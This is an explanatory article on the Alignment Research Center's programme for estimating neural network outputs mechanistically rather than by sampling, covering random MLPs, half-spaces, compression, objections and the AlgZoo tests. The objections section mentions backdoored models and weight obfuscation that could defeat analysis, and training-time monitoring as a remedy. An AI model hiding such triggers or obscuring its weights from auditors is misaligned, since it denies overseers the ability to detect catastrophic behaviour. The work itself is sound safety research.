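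Let M be an architecture and θ its weights. The network receives a context c and a random input x, and the quantity to estimate is its average output over x for a given c. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
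2. Its error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its mean squared error must be no larger than that of sampling with 10,000 runs. The third requirement remains informal.

Without the context c, the explanation could contain the answer for the estimator to copy. With a 100-bit context there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many to list. The error bound applies on average over contexts because the explanation can't depend on c, and a particular context might encode a complicated program whose structure the explanation does not describe.

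The principle is only about whether an explanation exists, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain", that also covers finding one. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training data, into finished weights T(s). For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error bound is the same as before, except that it averages over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small increase relative to the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

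The estimator does not have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose a training procedure tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. An explainer that follows the procedure can report that the network was chosen this way, but it may have no short proof that the network is unusual. ARC thinks a version with checkable explanations would have to multiply the estimator's allowed time by the length of θ, and doubts this would be practical.

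### The argument for the principle

ARC's argument uses a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit. A simple heuristic calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 sampled runs can detect the difference. A difference this large would not arise by chance in a circuit whose outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were unrelated, so the circuit must have some structure.

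Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs and are therefore correlated. If the explanation lists the shared inputs, the estimator can correct its calculation without running the circuit. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 502 of their 1,024 settings. There may be no particular reason for the number 502, since 1,024 coin tosses could easily give 502 heads. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits. The estimator can try all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needed to notice a difference.

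If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can try 512 of the settings and assume that half of the others give 1. Its mean squared error is then about 1/8,000, only four times better than the 1/2,000 from sampling. ARC expects many problems to have a range of budgets in which a mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

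The argument is an intuition rather than a proof, and it is hard to refute. If an estimator still does worse than sampling after receiving an explanation, ARC says the explanation must have left out some of the structure, so any failure can be blamed on the explanation. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold and point out that, if it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of different strategies, without having the networks play.

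### Solved and unsolved cases

Besides random MLPs, ARC has solved a problem about random half-spaces. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that another random vector x has a non-negative dot product with all of them. Each condition restricts x to one side of a plane through the origin. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros.

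The algorithm starts with the constant 1 and takes the k vectors one at a time. It multiplies its current polynomial in x by a function that is 1 on the allowed side of the new plane and 0 on the other, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree. After the last vector, it returns the exact average of the final polynomial. For two vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, the correct probability is 1/3. Degree-one polynomials give 1/4 + cos(60°)/(2π), or 0.330, while assuming independence gives 0.25.

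With a larger computing budget, the algorithm can use higher-degree polynomials. Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to match sampling. ARC reduced this to about 1/ε² by using Hermite polynomials. In a test Hilton presented, the algorithm's error fell slightly faster than sampling's as the budget grew. But his graph counted one polynomial term as one sample, although a term takes more computation, so it doesn't show at what budget the algorithm overtakes sampling.

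The half-space probability is the average of a product of k random functions, and ARC has developed fairly general methods for such random products. One application is estimating how often a random logical formula made of clauses joined by "and" is true. The formula is true only if every clause is true, so its truth value is the product of the clauses' values. Another is the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

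The explanation is empty in all these cases because nothing selected the vectors, formulas or matrices. The cases therefore don't test the part of the principle that matters for trained networks. ARC has not solved the half-space problem for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm, or even for random vectors from a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix.

ARC's first serious attempt to handle a trained network uses an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains the second. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because for some choices of second-layer weights the largest cumulants are not the low-order ones.

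ARC instead approximates the final pre-activation by a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a d-dimensional table, and each cumulant of the pre-activation is an infinite sum of terms built by multiplying these tables. The explanation supplies the tables and has enough room for them as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC believes an explainer could learn them during training.

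The algorithm is unfinished because it has to compute an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormously wide compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time available. For more moderate widths, ARC was still looking in 2025 for an efficient way to calculate the terms and to recognise those too small to matter. It saw reasons to expect the finished algorithm to be slower than sampling in practice, and other reasons to expect it to be faster. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as an open problem.

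### Coincidence, structure and compression

The argument from the circuit relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if a computation behaves in a way that a heuristic argument makes extremely unlikely, there must be a structural reason. For example, a random reversible circuit on N bits should act like a random rearrangement of its 2ᴺ possible inputs, so the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁵ for five bits. If someone finds a circuit that does this, there is probably a reason, such as its second half reversing its first. Similarly, if a trained network's mean output is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, ARC expects training to have put something in the weights that explains the difference.

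Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. In the simplest case, a weight matrix might be W = R + uvᵀ, where R is random and u and v are vectors. At width 256, W has 65,536 entries, while u and v together have only 512. An estimator could calculate the effect of uvᵀ separately and use cumulants for R. Hilton says that the explanations in ARC's algorithms are sometimes singular value decompositions, which break a matrix into pieces like uvᵀ. Wu and colleagues have not developed the idea further. The approach would fail if training left many weak dependencies spread across all the weights, because R would then not behave like a random matrix.

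A more general way to describe structure is as compressibility. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. It is small for a million zeros and almost certainly about a million bits for a million coin tosses. Any rare property makes a string compressible. If only one weight setting in 2²⁰ has a property, one can specify such a setting by describing the property and giving the setting's position in a list of all settings that have it. The position takes 20 fewer bits than the weights. Nobody could produce such a list for a real network, so ARC is interested in compressed descriptions that a computer can expand quickly.

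A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, although there is nothing to explain about it. A related measure, sophistication, is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is typical. Applying this idea to a trained network would mean finding a distribution from which its weights look like a typical random draw. Methods for random networks might then work with that distribution in place of independent Gaussian weights.

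A researcher at the Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without training data from people. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights, but running the program means repeating the training. The researcher suggests an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

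*Competing with sampling* outlines a way to use such descriptions. ARC would first look for an estimator that works on all networks that have no efficient compression. If a network does have one, the compressed version would be the explanation, and the estimator would be applied to that instead. This requires the average-case methods to work on every incompressible network, and it is unclear whether anyone could find the compression while training the network. The researcher concedes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

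### Objections and replies

ARC has publicised a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to its plans. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could explain everything a large network does. In reply, an ARC researcher agreed that the task is daunting but still considered it a promising aim.

Finding an explanation in finished weights may be infeasible even when a short one exists. Hilton's example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. It may be impossible to detect efficiently unless someone points it out. The problem could be much worse, and analysis could be hopeless, if somebody scrambled the network's weights using indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible for any program. It ensures that if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled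 version came from.

ARC proposes to address both problems by monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. The train-and-explain version of the principle assumes this is possible, but nobody has shown how to do it for a large model. Monitoring also doesn't help someone who receives only the finished weights. Because the estimator does not check the explanation, an outside auditor would have to trust whoever recorded it.

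Matolcsi also objects that much of what a network learns consists of empirical regularities that nobody can deduce from mathematics. A language model's weights may determine that it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but checking that answer requires facts about the world. Estimating how often the model is right, or how often its advice would do harm, requires such facts too.

The ARC researcher first replied that a formal theory of explanations for networks would be valuable even without the applications Matolcsi was criticising. Matolcsi answered that such a theory would still have to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic application to AI safety could avoid them, because any model that poses a serious risk will have learned from real data. The only possible exception they found was a case where both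 the input distribution and the catastrophe are formally defined, and they did not find it compelling. The researcher still expected empirical regularities to be easier to handle once there was a theory of explanations for mathematical facts, but accepted that both problems deserved some work in parallel.

ARC proposes to solve this by adding each fact to the explanation when the model learns it. If a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, the estimator would have that information when it calculates the probability of a catastrophe. This solution extends the plan to monitor training and depends on that plan.

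The researcher also took seriously Matolcsi's concern that errors in the estimate could be larger than the small probabilities being estimated. If a model fails with probability 10⁻⁹ but the estimate is typically off by 10⁻⁶, training the model to reduce the estimate may mostly change the error and leave the real risk unchanged.

Another difficulty is that people know real input distributions only through examples. ARC accepts learning them from samples, which can work well in simple cases. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and we want the probability that an input exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, this probability is 0.00135. Estimating it by counting how many of 1,000 samples exceed 3 gives a typical error of 86 per cent. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the probability from the Gaussian formula, gives a typical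 error of about 10 per cent.

This improvement depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian. No comparable formula describes what people type into a chatbot. One could train a generative model to imitate real inputs and analyse it and the original network as a single network, but the generative model would need an explanation too. The researcher at the Alignment Research Center says ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem. Learning from samples is also less safe if someone may have tampered with the data.

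### Tests on trained networks

The tests on trained networks in earlier sections gave mixed results. Covariance propagation predicted how noise around an image affects a digit classifier, but on Wu and Hilton's small transformers, importance sampling beat the methods based on activations. Hilton says ARC has not shown that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in realistic transformers.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has worked most on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, the task Wu used in his thesis. ARC aims to use each network's weights to estimate its accuracy on lists of standard Gaussian numbers.

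| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into regions where the difference between the two logits is a linear function. The network always gives the right answer in four of the regions. It would also always be right in the other two if the coefficients of the two inputs were equal in size, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in a thin wedge that covers about 1/(2π·2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate this accurately.

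ARC also measures understanding by counting bits of surprise. A check that was equally likely to go either way counts as one bit. The explanation of the smallest network uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of its weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the regions where they differ clearly, and about 22 for the two near-equalities, for a total of about 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and thinks the smallest network plausibly meets this standard.

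Checking every region becomes impractical in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. An estimate for a single network might be accurate by luck, so ARC tested whether the method matched sampling by adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

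The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them compute. Four of those five depend on what the largest number so far would be if one particular recent number were left out. Most of the remaining 11 have denser connections that ARC could not untangle. Using what it had learned, ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99 per cent accurate, but it still could not adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy. Sampling can estimate that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points from 10,000 runs, which take roughly 29 million multiplications, a trivial amount for a modern computer.

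ARC has challenged others to match sampling on this network and says it would regard success as a major research breakthrough. One outside researcher has since found that a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, closely fits the activations of four neurons (R² = 0.992). But the researcher fitted the formula to recorded activations, and a mechanistic estimate would have to derive such relationships from the weights. Another outside researcher found that disabling almost any part of the network sharply reduced its accuracy, so an estimate probably can't ignore the neurons that nobody yet understands.
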